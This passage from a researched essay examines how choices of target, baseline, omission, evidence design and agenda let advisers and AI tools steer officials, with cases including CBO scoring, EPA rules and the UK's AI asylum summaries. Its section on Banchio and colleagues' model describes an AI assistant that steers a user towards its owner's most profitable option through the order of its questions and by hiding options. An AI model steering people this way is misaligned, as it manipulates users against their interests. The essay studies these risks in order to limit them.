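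Cost was an understandable target because insurers already record it, while nobody keeps an equally tidy record of need. An insurer that only wanted to control spending would want this forecast, but the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs. Designers still often choose spending as the target, according to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), although alternatives exist. NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, notes that the bias falls significantly when the model accounts for health status as well as spending.

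A patient who appealed her score would probably have lost, because it predicted her costs reasonably well. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* observes that research on how people can reverse an algorithm's decision usually starts after someone has chosen what the algorithm will predict.

### The baseline for a tax cut

Human analysts with no power to decide have long had this kind of influence. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a dispute with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had approved. Congress wanted its own budget figures so that it would not have to rely on the president's. The office makes no policy recommendations, but its estimates shape bills. Congress's budget rules limit how much a bill may add to deficits, so sponsors redraft their bills to get an estimate within the limit.

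In 2025 the choice of baseline changed the estimated effect of a tax bill on deficits by almost $4 trillion. Republicans wanted to extend the 2017 tax cuts, which were about to expire. The usual current-law baseline assumes that expiring tax cuts will end, so extending them counts as lost revenue. An extension costs nothing under a current-policy baseline, which assumes that the cuts will continue. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) gives both results for the Senate's bill. Over ten years, it would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits under the current-law baseline, or reduce them by $507.6 billion under the current-policy baseline. Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports a similar difference for the final version.

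The choice also affected what the Senate could pass. The Senate was using a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but does not let a bill add to deficits after the years it covers. Making the tax cuts permanent would have broken that rule if their cost was measured against current law, but not if it was measured against current policy.

Each baseline is defensible. The current-law baseline compares passing the bill with doing nothing. The current-policy baseline compares it with the taxes people already pay, and few people in Washington expected all the cuts to lapse. But switching between baselines can leave some costs uncounted. The official 2017 estimate counted the temporary cuts only until they expired. If the 2025 estimate then treats their continuation as free, neither estimate includes what they cost after 2025.

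CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to the Senate Budget Committee's senior Democrat, explains that the committee's chairman had adjusted the baseline and that the office had prepared two estimates. In this case, the senator who specified the calculation had more power to frame the decision than the analysts who carried it out.

Changing the scope produced other totals. *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, used current law and added interest payments. The White House used current policy and added the expected effects of the president's other policies. White House economists concluded that deficits would fall by $8.87 trillion, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Anyone following the debate could compare these figures and ask why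 they differed, but the hospital's doctors had only one score for each patient and no score based on illness to compare it with.

### Money values for cleaner air

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a money value on the health gains from cleaner air. It estimated how much a rule would reduce pollution, how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and what people would pay to avoid such risks. The final step relies on the "value of a statistical life", which Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains with an example. If people will pay an average of $10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, preventing one expected death is worth $1 million.

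In January 2026 the EPA stopped estimating the money value of reducing ozone and fine particles, the two pollutants behind most of the benefits. It announced the change in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas turbines. It said it would still estimate tons of emissions and would return to money values once it was confident in the modelling. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported on an internal email that extended the new wording to all new clean-air rules.

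EPA argued that its old estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. That criticism is reasonable for its quick estimates, which multiplied tons of pollution by an average value per ton and so ignored how near the pollution was to people and how it reacted in the air. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, replied that the agency had for decades published ranges, confidence intervals and sensitivity tests alongside its central figures. It also pointed out that the turbine document discussed the uncertainty in costs in only six lines and still reported costs in dollars. The institute's argument is stronger, because uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range, while omitting the figure has the same effect on the total as valuing the benefit at zero.

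EPA also used two time horizons in the turbine document. It counted emissions and the running costs of the stricter controls only up to 2032, but it counted the fuel savings from more efficient turbines over their full 30-year lives. It reported a net saving of $34 million to $87 million, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. A rough calculation from EPA's yearly figures suggests that counting 30 years of running costs would add about $45 million in costs. The result would then range from a net cost of about $11 million to a net saving of about $42 million. EPA acknowledged that its method left out these later costs, and said it had probably overestimated the cost for each turbine.

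EPA made a larger decision in February, when it repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. Its analysis listed heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer among the known effects of breathing fine particles but did not quantify any of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. The agency had already changed the scope of such analyses twice, according to the National Law Review. In 2020 it mainly compared costs with the benefits of reducing the pollutants that the rule targeted, and in 2023 and 2024 it also relied on the health gains from simultaneous reductions in other pollutants.

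In September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, estimating in a fact sheet that this would save up to $310 billion. When it wrote the standards, EPA had estimated that they would cost industry $0.98 billion a year and bring $6.3 billion a year in health benefits, according to Great Lakes Now. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimated that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than double EPA's projected savings. That estimate uses its own baseline, which includes rapidly growing demand for electricity.

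The missing figures probably did not cause any of these decisions. The administration had promised to deregulate and might have done so whatever the analysis showed. Resources for the Future acknowledges that the law often does not allow an agency to base a rule on these estimates. The figures matter more for justifying a rule to the public. When EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, the first paragraph of its press release gave estimates of up to 4,500 premature deaths prevented and $46 billion in net health benefits.

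### Can words make up for a missing number?

In response to critics, an EPA spokesperson told Axios that not putting a money value on health effects does not mean ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). EPA head Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* reported that the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits.

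The general argument is good. A councillor who describes what relocation would do to a street where families have lived for three generations may persuade people more than a figure of 15 would. Some losses have no credible price, and the law sometimes requires officials to consider effects that nobody has measured.

Experiments suggest that people nonetheless give less weight to considerations described in words than to those given as numbers. In a 2024 paper, the psychologist Linda Chang and colleagues asked people to choose between two options, each better in one respect. They randomly varied which respect was shown as a number and which in words or pictures. People shifted towards the option that was better in the respect shown as a number. Most of these were short tasks for individuals, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a council or a ministry with weeks to deliberate.

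Doctors in the hospital study seem not to have corrected often for illness that the score missed. They could recommend patients whom the software had not selected automatically, and they had background information on those patients. If they had often made such corrections, the programme should have enrolled many more Black patients than the score alone implied. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that 18.2 per cent of the programme's patients were Black, close to the 17.7 per cent among those whom the software selected automatically. This is weak evidence, since enrolment also depends on which patients accept a place.

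The Colorado trial suggests the opposite, because the child-protection teams there seem to have looked more closely at what the score left out. Their meetings also gave people a chance to raise missing facts. With an automatic cut-off at the 97th percentile, nobody has that chance for the patients above it.

A precise price is often unnecessary. In the flood example, the wall leads by 15 when only cost and damage count, so the council needs to know only whether the habitat the wall would destroy and the habitat relocation would restore are together worth more than 15. An ecologist who won't put an exact value on a marsh might be willing to answer that. EPA could likewise have published the value per ton at which the health effects of its turbine rule would outweigh the savings.

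### AI that simulates and compares policies

Researchers are now building AI systems that compare whole sets of policies and involve all five choices at once. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding promising ways to reduce the harm that generative AI does through the media. The method starts with short stories that the language model GPT-4 wrote about a harm in the United States roughly five years ahead. Members of the public had read these stories and suggested remedies, such as requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation can be combined in just over two billion ways.

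A search program tries out combinations. For each one, a language model rewrites the stories as if those remedies were in force, and a model tuned to match the public's ratings scores how severe and widespread the harm now seems. The program looks for combinations with a high value of

*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

Here *M* is the fall in perceived harm, *C* is the cost of the remedies and *D* is how strongly the public supports them. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each matters (this *α* is unrelated to Aghion and Tirole's). The program selects only a few cheap and popular remedies when the three count equally, but a large and varied set when reducing harm has priority.

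Barnett and colleagues are open about most of their choices. They studied three harms from a list of 50, and they say that they measure perceived rather than actual harm. They gave severity a weight of 0.65 and the number of people affected a weight of 0.35, and they suggest that other analysts set their own. They also say that such simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them.

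The cost scores deserve more suspicion. The researchers set these themselves on a scale from 1 to 3, and they agreed only moderately. If any one of them judged a remedy legally or technically unworkable, it received a 4. Legal action by the government against news organisations that spread fake news got this score, although the public had rated it fairly highly. A policymaker who saw only the final combinations would not know that one expert's opinion can count so heavily against a remedy. The paper quotes with approval the idea that simulations let officials discard some policies from the agenda. That could save a great deal of effort, but it is also how Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions come about, because an option discarded this way may never reach anyone with the right to choose it.

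Scoring existing bills raises the same difficulty. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how strongly an AI bill emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The paper mentions the environment and intellectual property as other possible goals, but the tool does not score them. A bill to limit data centres' water use would therefore have no score for its main purpose.

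Carvão and colleagues argue that policy analysis cannot be value-neutral, because every framework involves choices about what to measure and how to weigh it, and that those choices should be visible and open to challenge. Their tool meets this standard better than the commercial language models that, they report, many policymakers and analysts already use to interpret and even score AI legislation. Those results vary with the model and the wording of the request, and the values built into them are rarely visible. A legislator who dislikes the tool's five goals can at least read the list and object, but if she asks a chatbot which of two bills is better, she may get a comparison that sounds just as confident without learning which goals it left out.

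## How can true but incomplete information settle a decision?

A legislator who gets a confident comparison of two bills can still ask what is missing from it. An adviser may calculate every effect correctly but pass on only some of them, which is called selective disclosure. In the flood example, a consultant who favoured the wall could report the costs, the avoided damage and the disruption that relocation would bring, but omit the effects on habitat and the village downstream. Economists first concluded that selective disclosure shouldn't work at all on a reader who knows what the adviser wants.

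### When silence gives the adviser away

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and whose commission rises with the amount he sells. He may report or conceal each piece, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument in the same year.

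Suppose a developer seeking permission to build has a drainage score for his site, from 0 to 100, and the council knows he has it. If the score is 100, he will show it, so the council can infer that a silent developer scored less than 100. A developer with 99 then does better to show his score than to be grouped with everyone who scored lower, so he shows it too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score. Only a developer with 0 gains nothing by showing his score. Economists call this unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same sequence for firms with good and bad news. In Milgrom's version, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. On this argument, the council can get full disclosure by forbidding lies,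 without requiring developers to disclose.

The result holds only if reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing. If disclosure is costly, people with poor results keep them back. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies this to the age of data: when certifying how recent an observation is costs anything at all, advisers certify fresh observations and stay silent about stale ones. Advisers can also withhold information when the reader has only a few actions to choose from, according to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022). A council that can only approve or refuse a site doesn't change its decision with every extra point of drainage, so one vague assurance can cover both the good sites and some that fall short.

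Ronald Dye's 1985 model changes a different condition, the one that matters most here, by leaving the council unsure whether the developer has a score. Suppose three developers in four have one, every score is equally likely, and a developer without a score can't prove it. Developers will then hide every score below about 33. At that cut-off, a silent developer is equally likely to have no score, with a site worth 50 on average, or to be hiding a score that averages about 17. A council that understands this will rate a silent developer's site at about 33, so a developer whose real score is 5 gains 28 points by saying nothing. The council's ratings are right on average, but it can't tell untested sites from sites with low scores.

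*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives a financial example. A trader with poor returns in his early years can leave those years out of his record, because investors do not know when he started.

Someone reading an AI system's answer is usually in the position of Dye's council, or a worse one. She rarely knows what the system calculated and discarded. A missing line nearly always has an innocent explanation, since no page can hold everything. Assuming the worst also requires knowing which way the adviser leans. A buyer knows that a salesman wants a sale, but a councillor who notices that the depot page has no rainwater figure cannot tell which plan the figure would have counted against. Most councillors will not notice the omission, and these disclosure models do not cover that case, because the readers in them always know which fact might be missing. Language models also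 sometimes make false statements, which Milgrom's salesman could not do.

A council could get closer to Milgrom's conditions by fixing a list of headings in advance and requiring either a figure or the words "not calculated" under each. Councillors would then at least see which figures were missing, though they might not interpret the gaps correctly.

### How people interpret a gap

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the reader. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected readers to react, which they judged accurately on average. Many readers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they had repeated feedback. If the council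 in the drainage example knew that every developer had a score, but assumed that any developer who didn't reveal it had an average score of 50, developers would withhold every score under 50.

AI users mostly lack feedback. A councillor may hear that the cellars on Mill Lane have flooded again, but she is unlikely to learn that her adviser had an estimate three years earlier.

People can also infer too much from missing information. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a safety measure in which an AI system withholds the predictions most likely to mislead and tells the user that it has done so. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states who treat patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A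 patient may have any combination of these, and each needs its own treatment.

Each clinician read nine case descriptions based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three causes. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers, who knew the right diagnoses, had replaced the mostly wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message: the AI might or might not have rated the condition as likely, and they should make their own assessment.

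These are the results for the conditions where the AI's prediction was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra overtreatment but did not reduce missed treatments. When the system indicated that it was abstaining, clinicians missed 42 per cent of the treatments patients needed, 11 percentage points more than with no AI. Their diagnoses followed the same trend.

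Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the change, but it would not explain why unneeded treatments stayed at their earlier level. The study was also an online survey, and clinicians on a ward might take more care.

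In the laboratory game, readers made little of missing information even when its absence was suspicious. Clinicians in the hospital study seem to have treated a neutral omission as a finding. If a council put "not calculated" beside rainwater, some councillors might therefore think that rainwater isn't a problem, so it would be worth testing the label on a few of them first.

### Honest evidence that is designed to persuade

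An adviser who must reveal everything he finds can still decide what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to question, but must report the full result honestly.

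With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. The prosecutor does best with an investigation between these extremes, one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent. For 100 defendants, it works out like this:

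| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convicts all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquits all 40 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get this result. She isn't making a mistake, because given what she has seen, each defendant she convicts is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, which makes convicting as good a decision as acquitting. She is certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent. Probability requires only that her beliefs about guilt average out to the 30 per cent she started with, which they do, since 0.6 × 50 per cent plus 0.4 × 0 is 30 per cent.

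The investigation has raised convictions from none to 60 in 100 cases, but it has not made the judge any more accurate. Without the evidence, she would have acquitted everyone and been right in 70 cases. With it, she is right about 30 of the 60 people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which again makes 70.

The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 50 per cent certainty of guilt. Certainty above that doesn't help him, so he gives it up to get more convictions. He would get fewer from a stricter judge. If she required 90 per cent, he could get at most about 33 convictions, because the 30 guilty people would have to make up nine-tenths of those convicted.

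Kamenica and Gentzkow assume commitment, meaning that the prosecutor fixes the investigation in advance, the judge knows which investigation he chose, and the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the result. They argue that this assumption is less artificial than it looks. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Tobacco companies that commission studies of smoking can limit how precise those studies are, even if suppressing the results afterwards would be difficult. Other examples are schools choosing to give coarse grades and agencies choosing how to score hospitals.

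Advisory software applies the same rule to every case, so its owner can commit to a rule more easily than a prosecutor can. Reporting a risk score in bands is one such rule, because whoever sets the boundaries decides which cases share a label. But the officials who read the label often have not seen the rule, which makes them easier to persuade than the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating can gain the prosecutor more than their model allows, but the proof assumes that the judge interprets each message correctly. If she wrongly believed the investigation was nearly perfect, he could use one that pointed to guilt every time, and she would convict all 100 defendants.

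A conviction rate, like an acceptance rate, does not show how evidence was used, because very different uses can produce the same rate. In a variation of the example in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a new prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations to win as many convictions as possible, only 20 per cent of defendants were guilty and half of those convicted were innocent. If earlier investigations revealed everything, 40 per cent of defendants were guilty.

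### Choosing a winner by ordering the votes

A group can lose control of its decision even when every member has all the facts. Suppose three councillors rank three plans for a site. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no plan beats both of the others.

If the council votes on two plans and then sets the winner against the third, whoever arranges the votes can choose the outcome:

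| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A against B | A |
| A against C | C | B against C | B |
| A against B | A | C against A | C |

The plan that enters last wins each time, assuming councillors vote for whichever of the two plans they prefer, without looking ahead. If they do look ahead, the first row changes. The second councillor sees that B would lose to A, her least favourite, so she votes for C in the first round, and C then beats A. The chair still picks the winner, because each of the three orders still produces a different one, but a chair who wants A has to use the second order instead of the first.

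In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a far more general result. It applies when policies differ along at least two dimensions, such as the number of flats and the amount of open ground, when each voter prefers policies closer to a personal ideal, and when every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can then lead the group from any starting policy to any other through a series of majority votes, provided that the chair can make as many proposals as needed and the voters pick the option they prefer in each vote without planning ahead. If the councillors disagree only about the number of flats, and each prefers numbers closer to an ideal, the theorem does not apply, because the middle councillor's preferred number beats every other number, whatever the order of the votes.

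Theorists long believed that voters who looked ahead would restrain the chair. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, found that this depends on the chair having to announce the whole agenda in advance. In their example, Z is the policy in force, and the chair ranks the options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The first voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y, the second X, Y, Z, W, and the third Y, Z, W, X. The chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and each beats the policy before it by two votes to one. The group ends up with W, although all three voters preferred Z.

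The voters can't avoid this outcome by looking ahead. If they reject Y in the first round, the chair still has two rounds left, which is enough to get from Z to X. Their first vote is therefore a choice between W and X, and a majority prefers W. They would all gain from an agreement to keep Z, but in the model nobody can commit to one. Ali and colleagues show that a chair who can adapt each proposal to the last vote will get her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This condition almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions. The chair also needs enough rounds and a deadline. Earlier work found that without a deadline, the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits her.

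Real committees are messier than this, but there is evidence that the agenda matters in them too. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) tested a theory of agendas on a large flying club that was deciding how many aircraft to have and of what types. They belonged to the club and had their own preferences about the fleet. Their agendas narrow the choice through successive votes between sets of options. The theory treats each voter as likely to use one of several decision rules, without assuming that voters are either naive or far-sighted. The outcome of one meeting could have been luck, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments, from which they concluded that the club's decision was no accident. The agenda alone seems able to control a decision within some range of circumstances, but they leave the limits of that range open.

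A later laboratory experiment adds a reason groups may tolerate this. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals. Chairs who controlled the order arranged it in their own favour, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs were more likely than other members to return support they had received. Members also traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals.

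An advisory system has this kind of power only if the people it advises adopt the order it proposes. A chatbot that drafts the running order for a council meeting may well have it, but a chatbot that lists three plans on a page does not. The circle also requires a group, since one person with a consistent ranking who compares all three plans will choose the same favourite in any order. To steer a single person by ordering her choices, an assistant has to exploit something else, such as her uncertainty about what she wants.

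### An assistant that steers by asking questions

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model a user who is searching for something, such as a restaurant, with an AI assistant whose owner earns more from some choices than from others. The user does not know the individual options. The assistant asks a question that divides them into groups, such as "casual or fine dining?", and she learns each group's average value to her. She picks the better group, and the assistant keeps dividing the group she picks until one option is left. This resembles the flying club's votes between sets, but with only one voter.

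Suppose a user is choosing among five restaurants that she would rate 10, 6, 5, 3 and 1 if she knew them, and the assistant's owner earns most from the one she would rate 6. The assistant asks whether she would like that restaurant or something else. The other four average 4.75, so she accepts. The assistant said nothing false, and she made the choice herself. The restaurant she would have loved was available, but the assistant's question grouped it with three worse ones.

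The same averaging protects her to some extent. Banchio and colleagues prove that no series of questions can lead her to an option worth less to her than the average of the full set, so in this example the questions cannot lead her to the restaurants rated 3 and 1. They also prove that the next question always offers her something at least as good as what she turned down. She therefore never regrets an earlier answer, and nothing during the conversation will alert her to the steering.

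The assistant in the model doesn't know her tastes. If it did, it would need only one question. Without that knowledge, a fixed order of recommendations can fail almost completely. If the assistant always starts with its most profitable restaurant, for example, she may turn it down and then choose the least profitable one. The best policy is to recommend single options in a partly random order. With *n* options, this earns more than 1/(*n* − 1) of what an assistant that knew her tastes would earn, even in the worst case, which is more than a ninth for ten restaurants.

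Banchio draws a political conclusion from this in an article for Bocconi University. He argues that real power now lies in which questions an assistant asks and in what order, and that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, which he says complicates demands for complete transparency. The first point follows from the model, but the second is much weaker because the fragility is a risk to the owner's earnings. A user has no reason to mind if an assistant whose interests differ from hers is less able to steer her.

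Banchio and colleagues, who did much of the work at Google Research, describe the paper as a theoretical exercise and do not claim that the policies are practical. They model an unusually passive user who answers the assistant's questions, asks none and takes whatever looks best at each step. People who already know which restaurant they want cannot be steered in this way.

### What limits this power

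Readers who understand how a system works are harder to mislead. In the hospital study, clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool missed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the AI abstained than when they worked without AI. Among clinicians who had used one, the increase was 2 points. Familiarity with the tools might explain the difference, but Jabbour and colleagues caution that the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

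A second source also helps, but it may not if the first source can plan for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor's result depends on his controlling all the evidence, which he would no longer do if an unexpected witness appeared. Suppose the witness can clear half of the innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor hasn't planned for the witness, 15 of the 30 innocent people his investigation pointed to are cleared, and convictions fall from 60 to 45. If he knows the witness is coming, he can choose a looser investigation that points to 60 innocent people along with the 30 guilty. The witness clears 30 of the innocent, and the judge convicts the remaining 60 defendants, as many as before. With these numbers, a witness he expects reduces convictions only by clearing more than four-sevenths of the innocent. The same would apply to a council's backup adviser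 if the main system's supplier knew what the backup checked and how well.

A user's ability to go elsewhere discourages omission more dependably. Banchio and colleagues extend their model to let the assistant hide options. If the user takes what she sees at face value and has nowhere else to go, the assistant does best by showing her only the most profitable option. If she can tell how good the hidden options are on average, and will leave when that average beats everything on display, the assistant never gains by hiding any. This condition is less demanding than Milgrom's because she doesn't have to know what each hidden option is.

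Users can also ask their own questions. A councillor who asks for the rainwater estimate exposes its absence, and if the system has a figure and its supplier has forbidden it to lie, it will either give the figure or conspicuously refuse. She can ask for all the plans to be compared at once instead of in pairs, or propose one herself, which ends the exclusive control over proposals that the chair needs in the voting models. The restaurant user can ask to see all five places and what each is like before she answers anything. These requests take very little effort, but people make them only if they suspect something is missing, and the restaurant user has had no sign that anything is.

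## What gets lost when AI summarises case files for officials?

An asylum interview in the United Kingdom can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the claim can now start from an AI summary of it. Much like the restaurant user, she can't tell from the summary alone whether it has left out a fact. But she also has the full transcript, so whether she notices an omission depends largely on how closely she still reads it.

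The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two advisory systems for asylum claims. One summarises the interview transcript. The other is a chat-style search tool that answers caseworkers' questions about a claimant's country by finding and summarising passages in the department's country policy notes. All asylum decision-makers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

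The Home Office has publicly said only that the summary tool uses a large language model. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) instead names GPT-4, which is older, but both models are far behind current ones.

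Neither tool decides a claim. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide one, in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). But both tools write new text. An ordinary search engine may miss passages, but it shows the ones it finds in their original wording. A tool that rewrites them can also drop a qualifier such as "usually" or "except in the north". Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that the search tool's answers are summaries of summaries, because the policy notes already condense outside reports.

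### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024 and published the results in April 2025 in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
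| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard with and without each tool. For the summary tool, this result is less reassuring than it looks, because caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that a specialist had approved, and they now use the tool without that check.

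The survey samples were small. The evaluation reports that 23 per cent of users, or about six of 26, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42 per cent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, though 77 per cent said they helped them understand a case quickly. For the policy search tool, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, and 5 per cent, or about two people, were not.

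None of the caseworkers interviewed about the summary tool thought it had influenced their decisions. Interviews are a poor way to detect such influence, since a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary omitted it wouldn't know they had missed it.

The 23 minutes saved amount to 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Ministers say that caseworkers must still read all the evidence, but Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool can save this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is probably true of some of the saving, but the Home Office describes the tool partly as a way for caseworkers to refamiliarise themselves with a case. Someone who had already read the whole transcript could save time by using the summary instead of rereading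 it, without skipping any evidence. The evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones, so it cannot show how much of the saving comes from each.

The Home Office acknowledged other weaknesses in its evaluation, which relied on staff self-reports, used offices chosen for their availability, and had too few cases to test whether effects differed for most groups of claimants. To keep the pilot technically simple, the designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries, so a caseworker who doubted a line had to search for its source. The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

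### What has come out since the rollout

Most of what is public about the live tools comes from a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, which drew on eleven written questions by two members of Parliament, two ministers' letters and the Home Office's answers to freedom of information requests. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and its report accuses the Home Office of incompetence. Its conclusions should therefore be read with some care, but the most important figures come from the Home Office itself.

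Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45, or 22 per cent, failed. Summaries that fail or that a checker flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed, or 15 per cent of the original 203.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked just 0.3 per cent of all summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that the estimate compares the 203 checks with roughly 70,000 cases over the four months, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many of those cases had a summary. If only one in ten did, the share would be nearer 3 per cent. Either way, hardly any summaries now get the check that every summary got in the pilot.

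The group also concludes that summaries have become less reliable since the pilot, when the Home Office removed 9 per cent. They may have, but the pilot and the live checks used different tests. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the live checks, a summary fails if the specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The Home Office set out this rule in September 2026, in an answer Illingworth quotes. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts in the interview, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

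A summary can score badly on the one criterion that measures omission and still pass, so the 22 per cent failure rate is a poor measure of how often important facts go missing. The check could still catch some omissions indirectly, because a specialist who notices a serious gap might call the summary useless.

The policy search tool is checked even less. The Home Office told Parliament that specialists would keep testing it after its introduction, according to Parallel Parliament. But Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that the testing had stopped, Electronic Immigration Network reports. The department logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, so someone could still review the answers later.

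The Home Office has given reasons for most of the practices its critics object to. It does not tell asylum applicants that it has used AI on their claims because it releases no details of its processes or tools to any claimant, and it says AI has not changed this. It has not entered the tools in the government's public register of algorithms because development began before registration became compulsory, and it says it is now completing the records. It plans no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It has not published the prompts (the model's standing instructions for writing summaries), and it refused five of the information requests on grounds of cost.

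The reason about registration is plausible, though registration is slow. The reason about audits is weak, because a tool that every caseworker can use is no longer on trial, and an audit does the most good before habits form. The policy on telling applicants made more sense when no summary existed. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary made from it, although they are most likely to notice what it leaves out.

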